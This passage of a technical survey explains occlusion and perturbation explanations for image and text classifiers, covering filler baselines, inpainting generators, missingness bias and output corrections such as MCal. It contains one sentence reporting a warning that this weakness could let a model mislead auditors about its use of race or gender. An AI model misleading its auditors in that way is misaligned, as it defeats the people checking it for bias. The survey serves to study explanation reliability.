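|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

They summarise this by saying that classifiers recognise blurred or greyed-out objects three times as often as objects removed by a generator. The ratio is three for blur but only 1.5 for grey.

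The result for noise is odd because noise leaves the outline of the bird visible and the generated background usually doesn't, so the classifier should have more information with noise. Either the noise also confuses the classifier or the generator sometimes paints part of the bird back in, and the test can't distinguish between the two. A low percentage therefore doesn't prove that a filler removes information without also confusing the classifier.

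### Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee's comparison

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines using Integrated Gradients, the Inception V4 classifier and four ImageNet photographs. They began with flat colours and then tried image versions of the baselines that Haug and colleagues later tested on tables:

- **Maximum distance:** No pixel equals its baseline, but the baseline works much like a photographic negative and retains a lot of information about the picture.
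- **Blur:** The maps favour fine detail over pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- **Uniform noise:** A single noise image leaves random gaps in the map, which averaging over many noise images reduces.
- **Noise centred on the photograph:** Averaging again gives smoother maps. If the noise is very strong, this baseline approaches uniform noise.
- **Training images:** Averaging over real photographs avoids favouring one colour, but the scores take more samples to settle.

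Sturmfels and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs and tracked how fast the output fell. The training-image and uniform-noise baselines did better than most. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble its filler. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about the same and only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

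The study doesn't cover occlusion, and its rankings may not apply there. Integrated Gradients fades in the entire photograph from the baseline, while occlusion alters one patch of an otherwise intact photograph, and the edges of that patch can affect the model's output. Two biases do carry over, because they arise wherever the filler barely changes the pixels. A solid colour can hide the importance of pixels close to that colour, and blur favours detailed areas over smooth ones.

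### Guessing from a narrow frame

Prediction difference analysis, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, fills each window with content that is likely given the pixels around it:

1. Fit a normal distribution to small patches from many images, to capture how neighbouring pixels vary together.
2. Place a 10-by-10 window on the image, inside a patch of 14 by 14. This leaves a frame of known pixels two pixels wide.
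3. Draw ten fillings that are likely given the frame, run the classifier on each and average the probability of the category.
4. Convert the original and the averaged probability to log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), and subtract the second from the first.
5. Move the window by one pixel and repeat, averaging overlapping windows as in ordinary occlusion.

Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. With base-2 logarithms, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 scores 2, because the odds drop from 4 to 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96 also scores about 2, although the probability drops by only 0.03.

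Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional replacement with marginal replacement, which fills the patch with pixels from the same position in other photographs. Judging by eye on a few photographs, they found that the conditional maps concentrated more on the object and that the marginal maps gave too much weight to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, such as those on a saxophone.

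*Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) argues that a small frame makes the guesses less accurate because it leaves out the wider context. A strip two pixels wide can show that the window probably contains white fur, but not that the window lies where a dog's eye should be.

### Letting a neural network fill the gap

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) filled the covered part of the photograph using a generative inpainting network, which learns to complete photographs with missing areas. The network used the whole visible part of the photograph as context.

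Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence high once the generator has filled in the rest. Each pixel starts with a 50 percent chance of being kept. FIDO uses these chances to draw random masks, has the generator fill the gaps, runs the classifier and adjusts the chances. After 300 rounds, which take about a minute, the chances form the map. The adjustment uses the classifier's gradients, so FIDO, unlike occlusion, isn't model-agnostic.

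Chang and colleagues also tried the opposite search, for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier lose confidence. This search highlighted more irrelevant specks. They suspect this is because it is too easy to find small changes that favour one of the 999 other categories.

They ran FIDO with six fillers on 50,000 photographs and graded the maps in two ways. The saliency metric crops the photograph to the highlighted area, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it, rewarding small crops that the classifier still recognises. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which the highlighted area doesn't match a box that people drew around the object. Lower is better for both:

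| Filler | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Weaker generator | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Stronger generator | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The stronger generator scores best on the first measure and worst on the second. Chang and colleagues consider the second measure less suitable because a few pixels can be enough for the classifier, and these need not fill a box around the whole object.

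The generator may also have contributed. If it can repaint a bird from a beak and an eye, FIDO can discard the rest of the bird without lowering the classifier's score. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave the same generator only the bird and had it complete the background, it painted feathers and beaks there. Shih and colleagues argue that maps made with a ready-made generator therefore reflect the generator more than the classifier.

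Agarwal and Nguyen used this generator in ordinary occlusion, with a patch of 29 by 29 pixels that moved three pixels at a time. Compared with a grey patch, it reduced the localisation error on 2,000 photographs from 41.9 to 38.95 percent, but drawing a box around the entire photograph gives about the same error. In LIME, the error fell from 28.05 to 26.55 percent, so changing the filler mattered much less on these measures than changing the method.

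### When the generator puts the object back

A more basic problem is that the generator may redraw what the mask was supposed to remove. In a photograph of rose hips used by Lindl and colleagues, the mask covered three of the fruits but left slivers of their edges visible. The inpainting network LaMa reconstructed the fruits from these slivers, and the classifier remained confident. When the researchers widened the mask by eight pixels, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

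Suppose the output falls by d when the object is gone, and the generator puts back an equivalent object in a share r of its fillings. The average score is then (1 − r) × d. If d is 0.8 and r is 0.9, the object scores 0.08, less than a minor detail that lowers the output by 0.1 and never reappears. A low score can therefore mean either that the classifier doesn't need the object or that the generator often puts an equivalent one back.

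The problem is worse for backgrounds. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. The generator replaces masked snow with more snow, and if the mask covers the dog, it may paint snow there too, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

To put numbers on this, let the output be the share of the photograph covered by snow, with 70 percent snow and 30 percent dog. Each patch covers 10 percent of the photograph, and the generator always paints snow:

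| Patch | Score with a grey filler | Score with the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| Dog | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 |

The grey filler shows that the model depends on snow. The generator hides this dependence and makes the dog look like evidence against "husky", although dogs have no effect on the model's output.

In the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, a patch scores high only if it matters for the prediction and is also hard to predict from its neighbours. By that standard, a score of zero for one patch of snow is correct, because the rest of the photograph already shows that the ground is snowy. Conditional occlusion gave both copies of the duplicated column zero for the same reason.

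The reply works if the aim is to measure what a patch adds to its surroundings. It is little help in checking whether a classifier has learned to rely on snow, for which a grey patch is more informative despite its artefacts. The reply also assumes that the generator's output matches what real photographs would contain. LaMa was trained on scenes and faces, so how often it redraws a rose hip may have little to do with how predictable rose hips are. Looking at the filled images helps a lot, because if the object is still visible, a score near zero is no evidence that the classifier ignores it.

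### Patch size and filler together

A larger patch of flat colour hides more of the image, but when the patch is filled with generated content, its size also affects what the generator paints. A small patch in the middle of an object leaves enough of the object visible for the generator to restore it, so the score stays near zero. A patch that covers the whole object is usually filled with background. If the patch is larger still, the generator has to generate most of the scene from little context.

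The frame in Zintgraf and colleagues' method has the same effect. When they varied the window size, they kept the frame two pixels wide. The method therefore predicts a single pixel from 24 known neighbours, the 100 pixels of a 10-by-10 window from 96, and the 900 pixels of a 30-by-30 window from 256. Larger windows score higher partly because their contents are harder to predict.

Filling the covered patch with generated content instead of grey can make occlusion maps less sensitive to patch size. Agarwal and Nguyen made maps of 1,000 photographs with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide. The maps changed less across patch sizes with generated content than with grey on two measures of visual similarity, but there was no clear difference on a third measure, which compares the ranking of the pixels.

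Widening the mask reduces the risk of redrawing but also erases parts of neighbouring regions. Lindl and colleagues tried margins of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels with LIME and LaMa on 100 photographs. The saliency metric, where lower is better, averaged −1.766, −1.816, −1.733 and −1.692, compared with −1.625 for LIME with flat colours. The eight-pixel margin that removed the rose hips had the worst average of the four, perhaps because it erased too much of the neighbouring regions. These differences are small for 100 photographs, so the best margin remains uncertain.

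### Diffusion models as fillers

Some recent studies fill the gap with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. The analyst can use the prompt to influence what appears in the gap, but the prompt also becomes part of the baseline.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) fills the masked parts of an image using Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, with the name of the classifier's second choice as the prompt. The filler provides evidence for a rival category, much like the generated baselines of Shih and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues had to mask 16-pixel blocks because the model filled scattered single pixels poorly. They masked no more than half of the image because beyond that the model often just added a second object.

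Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion to examine a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. When they masked whole seals and prompted Stable Diffusion to fill the gaps with natural background, the network detected no seals in 36 of 44 photographs. When they kept the seals and replaced the background, it missed them in only 6.4 percent of 660 composite images. These results are good evidence that the network relies more on the seals than on the ice around them.

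Replacing seals with boats was less successful. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a convincing boat, and the network still labelled half of those boats as seals. Two replacements looked alike, but the network detected nothing in the first and a seal, with a confidence of 0.45, in the second. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues fixed the random seed, so each result depends on a single filling. Averaging over several fillings, as Zintgraf and colleagues did, would show how much the result varies.

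Studies also differ in their choice of generator. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues preferred Stable Diffusion because they found that LaMa often filled in images unrealistically or incompletely. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because LIME typically needs 1,000 altered images per explanation and diffusion models are too slow for that. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa, compared with 4 seconds with flat colours.

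LaMa's images were also much closer to real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image statistics on which lower values mean more realistic images. LaMa scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for flat colours and 56.5 for the older generator that Agarwal and Nguyen had used. But a generator that restored every masked object perfectly would score best, so realism alone is a poor reason to choose a filler.

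Lindl and colleagues also explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is complete agreement. Flat colours scored 0.889, LaMa 0.852 and the older generator 0.723. Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite, that LIME was more consistent with the same older generator. The two studies used different classifiers and measures of agreement, which may explain the conflict. Lindl and colleagues suggest that generated fillings vary because the content of one region depends on which others are also masked. Occlusion should largely avoid this, since it masks one patch at a time.

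Speed is a bigger obstacle for occlusion. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues needed about three seconds per image to remove seals with simple rectangular masks. At that rate, filling each of the 729 windows in the earlier example once would take about 36 minutes, and filling each ten times would take about six hours. For now, diffusion models seem better suited to removing a few chosen objects than to filling every window across a whole photograph.

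## When the altered input is unlike anything the model was trained on

A photograph with a grey square is unlike the photographs that most image classifiers were trained on, so it is an out-of-distribution input, like a table row with an impossible combination of values. So when occlusion changes the output, the covered patch may have held information that the model needs, or the model may be reacting to the square itself.

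The score splits the same way. Let x′ be the altered input, and let e be the model's average output over all realistic ways of filling the covered patch:

occlusion score = f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − e] + [e − f(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information, and the second is the effect of the replacement itself. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of "dog", and covering an ear with grey lowers it to 0.6. If realistic fillings give 0.8 on average, the lost information accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 drop and the grey for 0.2. The second bracket can be negative, for example if the grey looks like elephant skin in a picture of an elephant.

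Nobody can list every realistic filling, so e is hard to measure. The first bracket is also the score under conditional replacement, so it is zero for anything the surroundings already reveal.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the reaction further into the effects of the filler's colour and the mask's shape. They covered objects in ImageNet photographs along their exact outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved these to the opposite corners. The rearranged mask covers the same area but no longer traces the object and leaves parts of it visible, so accuracy should rise. For sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less with black or grey masks than with a method that largely conceals the outline from the network. The network had probably been recognising these objects from the mask's outline, helped by its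 colour, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. In such cases, occlusion gives the object too low a score.

A black filler caused the opposite error. The network often mistook the prairie grouse for another bird, the black grouse. Part of that drop in accuracy comes from the filler's colour, so the covered bird would get too high a score.

### Measuring missingness bias

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in predictions that comes from the replacement itself. In a clear example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), blacking out patches of a brain scan pushed a classifier's predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. The shift persisted when the researchers avoided covering the central patches,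 where a tumour is most likely to be.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each category on clean and on altered inputs. Let pₖ be the share of clean inputs for which category k comes first, and qₖ the share of altered inputs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

missingness bias = sum over all categories k of qₖ × log(qₖ / pₖ)

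The bias is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. If the model labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 80 percent of the altered ones, the bias is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

This measure doesn't detect errors that cancel out. If covering patches made the model mislabel ten tumour scans as "healthy" and ten healthy scans as "tumour", the share of each label would stay the same and the measure would be zero.

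The measure also doesn't fully separate the two causes. Suppose 60 percent of scans are healthy and someone covers every scan completely. The best guess is then "healthy" every time, so even a model that predicts as well as possible has a bias of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. The measure is easier to interpret when enough of the input remains visible to identify the category.

Jain and colleagues used a related measure, the entropy of the predicted categories, which is high when predictions are spread evenly. If the predictions on the clean inputs are spread evenly over K categories, the KL divergence equals log K minus the entropy on the altered inputs, so each measure can be calculated from the other.

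### Crosswords and mazes

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of the patches. They blacked the patches out for ResNet-50 but could leave them out for ViT-S, because a transformer processes an image as a set of patches.

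When half of each image's patches were blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ResNet-50 classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were removed, whereas ViT-S classified it as a flatworm twice and a sea slug once. The network seems to be classifying the mask, since a photograph covered in scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword.

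To check whether lost information could explain the shift, Jain and colleagues also removed the least salient patches first, using a saliency map of ResNet-50 as a rough guide. The predictions still changed quickly. The researchers then measured how close in meaning the new predictions were to the original ones. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while those of ViT-S usually remained relevant even when they changed.

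This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both networks, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so some of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. Leaving the patches out of ViT-S's input instead reduced the bias further.

In their other tests, three more convolutional networks showed the bias, as did a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Replacing black with the average colour, a random colour or random noise made little difference. Blur reduced the bias, but it also removes less information. The bias was weaker with very large patches, perhaps because a few big rectangles look less like a puzzle.

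Balasubramanian and Feizi found more direct evidence that the pattern of blacked-out patches matters. Blacking out random patches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most salient patches first. If lost information were the main cause of the drop, removing the most salient patches should do more damage. They explain that salient patches tend to be adjacent, so the mask they form looks less like a maze than a random one.

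### Eight colours, 28 pairs

LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs for many altered images, so missingness bias can distort all the scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight baseline colours, including black, white and bright yellow, made by turning red, green and blue each fully on or off. They used 1,000 altered images per explanation and compared the lists of highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. They measured agreement as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

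For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. Two random choices of 20 patches out of 196 share only about two patches, an agreement of about 0.05. An analyst who switched from a black filler to a white one could therefore get an almost entirely different list of important patches.

Missingness bias may not explain all of this disagreement. Even without it, scores depend on the baseline colour, as they do in a linear model. The eight colours are also more extreme than the grey most people use.

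The explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly, but only because the colour never enters the calculation when patches are left out. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest gives better evidence. On ViT-S, this changed the predictions faster than removing random patches, but on ResNet-50 the two hardly differed.

Sridhar and colleagues also warn that this weakness can let a model mislead auditors about its use of sensitive attributes such as race or gender.

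### When only one patch is missing

LIME typically removes about half of the patches at once, while occlusion removes one. A 16-by-16-pixel window covers about 0.5 percent of a 224-by-224 image, so the occluded image is much closer to the training data than the images LIME produces.

How much this helps depends on the model. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed random patches in several ways, including setting them to zero, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Most methods caused only small changes when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Covering one small patch should therefore cause little missingness bias in such a transformer.

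Larger patches can have a substantial effect. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and replaced one with the average colour. For each photograph, they chose the patch whose removal did the most harm. They then trained the networks further, with one random patch missing from half of the training images, and repeated the test:

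| Network | Accuracy on intact images | Accuracy with the worst patch missing | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 76.1% | 41.9% | 34 |
| ResNet-50, after further training | 76.9% | 54.0% | 23 |
| ViT-B/16, original | 81.4% | 57.9% | 24 |
| ViT-B/16, after further training | 82.7% | 64.6% | 18 |

The extra training removed about a third of the fall for ResNet-50 and just under a quarter for ViT-B/16, a larger transformer than ViT-S. These shares roughly estimate how much of the damage came from the unfamiliar filler, but they may be too high, because the training could also have taught the networks to make better use of the remaining patches. Choosing the worst of 16 patches also exaggerates the fall, so covering a typical patch should do much less harm.

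The earlier experiment by Agarwal and Nguyen is closer to an ordinary case. Their grey patch covered about 6 percent of the photograph. Placed outside the object, it changed the probability about twice as much as generated content did, so perhaps half of the change came from the grey.

The effect of the model's reaction to the unfamiliar input on an occlusion ranking depends on how large the reaction is compared with the scores and whether it varies between patches. Suppose the information lost by covering patch A lowers the output by 0.01, and the information lost by covering patch B lowers it by 0.03. If the grey square itself lowers the output by another 0.05 in both places, the scores are 0.06 and 0.08, and their order is still correct. But if the square stands out more at A and lowers the output by another 0.07 there and 0.02 at B, the scores are 0.08 and 0.05, and the order is reversed.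 Small windows reduce this bias, but they also reduce the real effects, so they don't necessarily make the ranking more reliable.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes a version of occlusion that scores each altered image for how closely it resembles normal data, and uses this inlier score to adjust the map. No such weighting can recover the missing measurement. If a low weight shrinks the difference in outputs, an important patch can score near zero just because its altered image looks unusual. If the weight shrinks only the altered output, an irrelevant patch can score almost as high as the original probability.

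### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues remove a patch by deleting its token before these layers. The model then receives no filler in place of the patch.

This takes no extra training, but it requires access to the model's internals, so the method is no longer model-agnostic. It also works only on whole tokens. If a 16-pixel window is offset from the token grid by eight pixels in both directions, it overlaps four tokens. Jain and colleagues drop every token that the removed region touches, which in this case removes four times the intended area.

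An image with missing tokens can still be out of distribution. Jain and colleagues concluded that transformers don't need retraining, because training ViT-S with half of its tokens missing barely changed how often its predictions flipped. Covert, Kim and Lee found that further training helped considerably once many patches were missing. The results may conflict because the first study measured changes in the top category and the second measured changes in the probabilities. A probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the top category. Occlusion scores depend on the probabilities, so the second result is more relevant to them, although it matters little when only one patch is missing.

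Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a similar method for convolutional networks. At each layer, it fills a narrow border inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, applies the layer's filters, and passes the updated mask to the next layer. The border prevents the sharp edge that a block of zeros would create. With half of each image missing in 16-pixel patches, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70 percent of photographs correctly.

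Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 photographs divided into 16-pixel patches, the similarity between LIME's scores and the outline of the object was 0.25 with layer masking, compared with 0.02 with a black baseline and 0.08 with a grey one. Closer agreement with the object doesn't prove that the scores describe the classifier better, because a classifier can rely on the background. The method also requires replacing every layer of the network with a version that can handle a mask.

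### Training with masked inputs

Another remedy is to include altered images in the training data. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable, and LIME's explanations became clearly better than random ones.

Training takes a long time, though. A ResNet-50 took them about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The further training that Hesse and colleagues used took about seven hours. A more basic problem, as with retraining without a feature, is that the scores then describe a new model.

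Hesse and colleagues checked how much their training had changed ResNet-50. The probability it gave the correct category differed from the original network's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and a different network, VGG-16. This suggests that the training changed its predictions on normal images only slightly, but the two versions could still respond differently when a patch is missing.

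Covert, Kim and Lee trained a copy of the model to reproduce the original model's predictions from partial images. The best possible copy would output the average of the original model's predictions over all images that share the visible part. If ten equally likely photographs look the same outside the covered patch, and the original model gives "dog" a probability of 1 for seven of them and 0 for the other three, the copy should output 0.7. This average is the quantity e from the start of the section, so a perfect copy would remove the reaction to the filler and leave only the effect of lost information. A real copy only approximates this average, and the result is still a conditional score, which has the same problems with duplicated features.

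Training may also fail to cover every kind of mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches. It handled large grey areas well, but for categories such as sunglasses it still seemed to use the shape of the mask.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs with a method called MCal. It takes the raw scores z that the model produces for an altered input, before their conversion to probabilities, and replaces them with

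Wz + b

Here W is a matrix with one row and one column per category, and b contains one number per category. They fit these as follows:

1. Run the frozen model on clean inputs and note the top category for each.
2. Replace a certain share of the features in each input and record the raw scores.
3. Adjust W and b so that the corrected scores give the clean top category as high a probability as possible, using the standard cross-entropy loss.
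4. Repeat this for other shares, and correct each altered input with the version fitted to the nearest share.

The fitting problem is convex, so it has no misleading local optima, and fitting took five seconds or less in the timing runs. With m categories, the correction has m² + m numbers to fit. This is only 20 for the four categories of brain scan but about a million for ImageNet, where the correction could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of W in such cases.

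They tested MCal on eight medical datasets with three kinds of model. The image model was the transformer ViT-B/16, with black patches as the filler. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a placeholder string in place of words. The table model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with column averages as the baseline. The figures below are the KL measure, averaged over different shares of missing features:

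| Data | No correction | Retrained on altered inputs | Built-in handling of missing features | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.004 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.009 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
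| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.213 | below 0.001 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.007 | 0.285 | 0.003 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. MCal had an advantage in this comparison because it used a separate correction for each share of missing features, while retraining produced a single model. With one correction for all shares, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

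Built-in handling of missing values did surprisingly badly, so a model that accepts them evidently doesn't always handle them sensibly. In the image model, masking the transformer's attention to the missing patches, which is close to dropping tokens, increased the bias on brain scans. XGBoost accepts blank entries, but using them increased the bias on two of the three tables.

### What the correction can hide

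MCal learns to restore the clean prediction, but sometimes the prediction should change. Suppose a model classifies 100 clean scans as "tumour", and someone blacks out one patch in each. The patch covers harmless tissue in 90 scans and the tumour in ten. In all 100, the raw scores move to the same values, which favour "healthy" but which no healthy scan produces.

MCal receives only the raw scores, which don't show whether the tumour in a scan has been hidden. It learns to map these scores to the clean prediction of "tumour", so it restores that prediction in all 100 scans. This removes an artefact in 90 of them, but in the other ten it removes the effect occlusion is supposed to measure, and the patch containing the tumour scores about zero.

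Real cases will usually be less extreme. If covering a tumour produces the same raw scores as a healthy scan, MCal can't restore the "tumour" prediction without also misclassifying healthy scans, so some of the effect of covering the tumour remains. Sridhar and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every proportion of missing features, so the correction does more than distort the outputs. The copy trained by Covert, Kim and Lee is less prone to this problem because it receives the visible pixels, which it can use to detect whether a tumour is still there.

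The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker than the evidence that it reduces the bias. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, and the corrected model's confidence fell less than the original's. But a correction that always restored the clean prediction would score perfectly on this test, and on the KL measure, whichever features were kept.

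Removing the highest-ranked features also changed the corrected model's output less than the original's. Sridhar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness, but it could equally mean that the correction hides real effects. A better test would cover known tumours in some scans and harmless tissue in others, and check that the corrected output falls only when a tumour is covered.

For occlusion, the shift b matters less than one would expect from the table. If the analyst measures raw scores and applies the same correction to the original and the altered input, the difference is (Wz + b) − (Wz′ + b) = W(z − z′), so b cancels. If the analyst corrects only the altered input, b changes every patch's score by the same amount, which preserves their order but can give a nonzero score to a patch that the model ignores. In both cases, only W can change the order. The scores also describe the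 model and its correction together, so anyone who wants to understand the original model should look at the uncorrected scores as well.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, warn that arbitrary corrections of this kind can distort the behaviour one is trying to explain. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They fit a separate temperature for each range in how many features are missing, using inputs whose correct categories are known. The aim is calibration, meaning that predictions made with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time.

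A theorem in their paper implies an exact split for a whole dataset. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives the correct category a low probability. Replacing features changes the loss by

increase in loss = information lost from the outputs + increase in calibration error

ReCalX reduces only the second term. But the first term includes more than the information in the patch. If a grey square makes a network output "maze" for both dogs and cats, its outputs lose information about the animal even when the animal is still visible.

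Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes which category ranks first. ReCalX therefore can't reverse a prediction's flip from "tumour" to "healthy", though the flip remains visible. In a model with two categories, it can't change the order of the occlusion scores either, because every image with one missing patch gets the same temperature. It can make the sizes of the scores more trustworthy, but if a grey square stands out more in one place than another, the ranking will still be wrong.

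## Deleting, masking and replacing words

Grey can passably replace a missing image patch because it lies between black and white, but words have no such middle value. Before a language model processes a sentence, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are only labels, so zero does not in itself mean that a word is missing. In the vocabulary of BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, token zero is padding, which lengthens short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have the same length.

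The simplest way to occlude a word is to delete it. Deleting "film" from "the film was not good" leaves "the was not good", which is ungrammatical, and shifts every later word one position earlier. Deleting "not" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. The scores for the two words are therefore measured against different kinds of sentence.

A placeholder token keeps the other words in position, but none of the usual placeholders means "nothing". Padding normally appears only after the end of a sentence. The unknown-word token stands for a word outside the vocabulary, so it suggests a rare word. The mask token marks the gaps that BERT learns to fill during pretraining, but it usually doesn't appear in the data used to fine-tune a classifier built on BERT.

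Two other options work inside the network. One sets the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to zero. The other changes the attention mask, a setting that makes a transformer ignore chosen positions, to hide the word without shifting the other words.

Finally, the analyst can apply conditional replacement to text by using a language model to generate words for the gap and estimate how likely each one is. The analyst then runs the classifier on each version of the sentence and averages the outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

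### One sentence, three rankings

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a classifier gives "the film was not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative. In the position of "not", the language model assigns probabilities to "not" (0.5), "very" (0.3) and "pretty" (0.2), and the classifier's outputs with these words are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.12. The weighted average is 0.48, so "not" scores 0.90 − 0.48 = 0.42. In the position of "good", the candidates are "bad" (0.4), "good" (0.2), "perfect" (0.2) and "released" (0.2), with outputs of 0.10, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.50. The weighted average is 0.40, so "good" scores 0.50.

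The table gives each word's score, with the output after the change in brackets:

| Word | Deleted | Mask token | Language-model substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.01 (0.89) | 0.02 (0.88) | 0.00 (0.90) |
| film | −0.02 (0.92) | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.01 (0.89) |
| was | 0.00 (0.90) | 0.10 (0.80) | 0.00 (0.90) |
| not | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.42 (0.48) |
| good | 0.20 (0.70) | 0.15 (0.75) | 0.50 (0.40) |

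Deleting words gives "not" by far the highest score. Masking them gives "film" a higher score than "good", even though "film" expresses no opinion, because this classifier's confidence happens to drop when the mask token replaces "film". Replacing words with substitutes gives "good" the highest score.

"Not" scores low in the last column because the language model fills in the original word half the time, which leaves the output unchanged. Image generators that repaint a masked object lower scores in the same way. If the analyst left the original word out of the average and rescaled the other probabilities, "not" would score 0.84 and "good" about 0.63, so "not" would rank first again.

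### From erasure to substitution

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied occlusion to text, calling it "erasure". They first erased single numbers in a word's embedding by setting them to zero, then erased whole words. In both cases, the score is the increase in the loss after erasure, divided by the original loss. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label.

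Dividing by the original loss inflates the scores of confident predictions. If erasing a word lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the score is 5.6. An equal drop in p, from 0.99 to 0.59, gives a score of more than 50. The word "masterpiece" scored 104 in a network that processes each sentence in both directions, compared with 3.3 in a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues interpret such gaps as greater sensitivity to words that express sentiment, but some of the difference may come from greater confidence.

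The scores measure each word's effect on the correct label, so a negative score identifies a word that made the model less likely to predict that label. The lowest score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review. "Bonehead" also had a negative score in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In both cases, the network seems to have relied on the word's usual sentiment without accounting for the context.

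They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. A hotel review of 120 words has 2¹²⁰ possible subsets, too many to test, so they trained a second network to choose the words by trial and error, rewarding it more when it changed the decision with fewer deletions. This can find redundant evidence that single deletions miss, such as "filthy" and "disgusting" in the same review.

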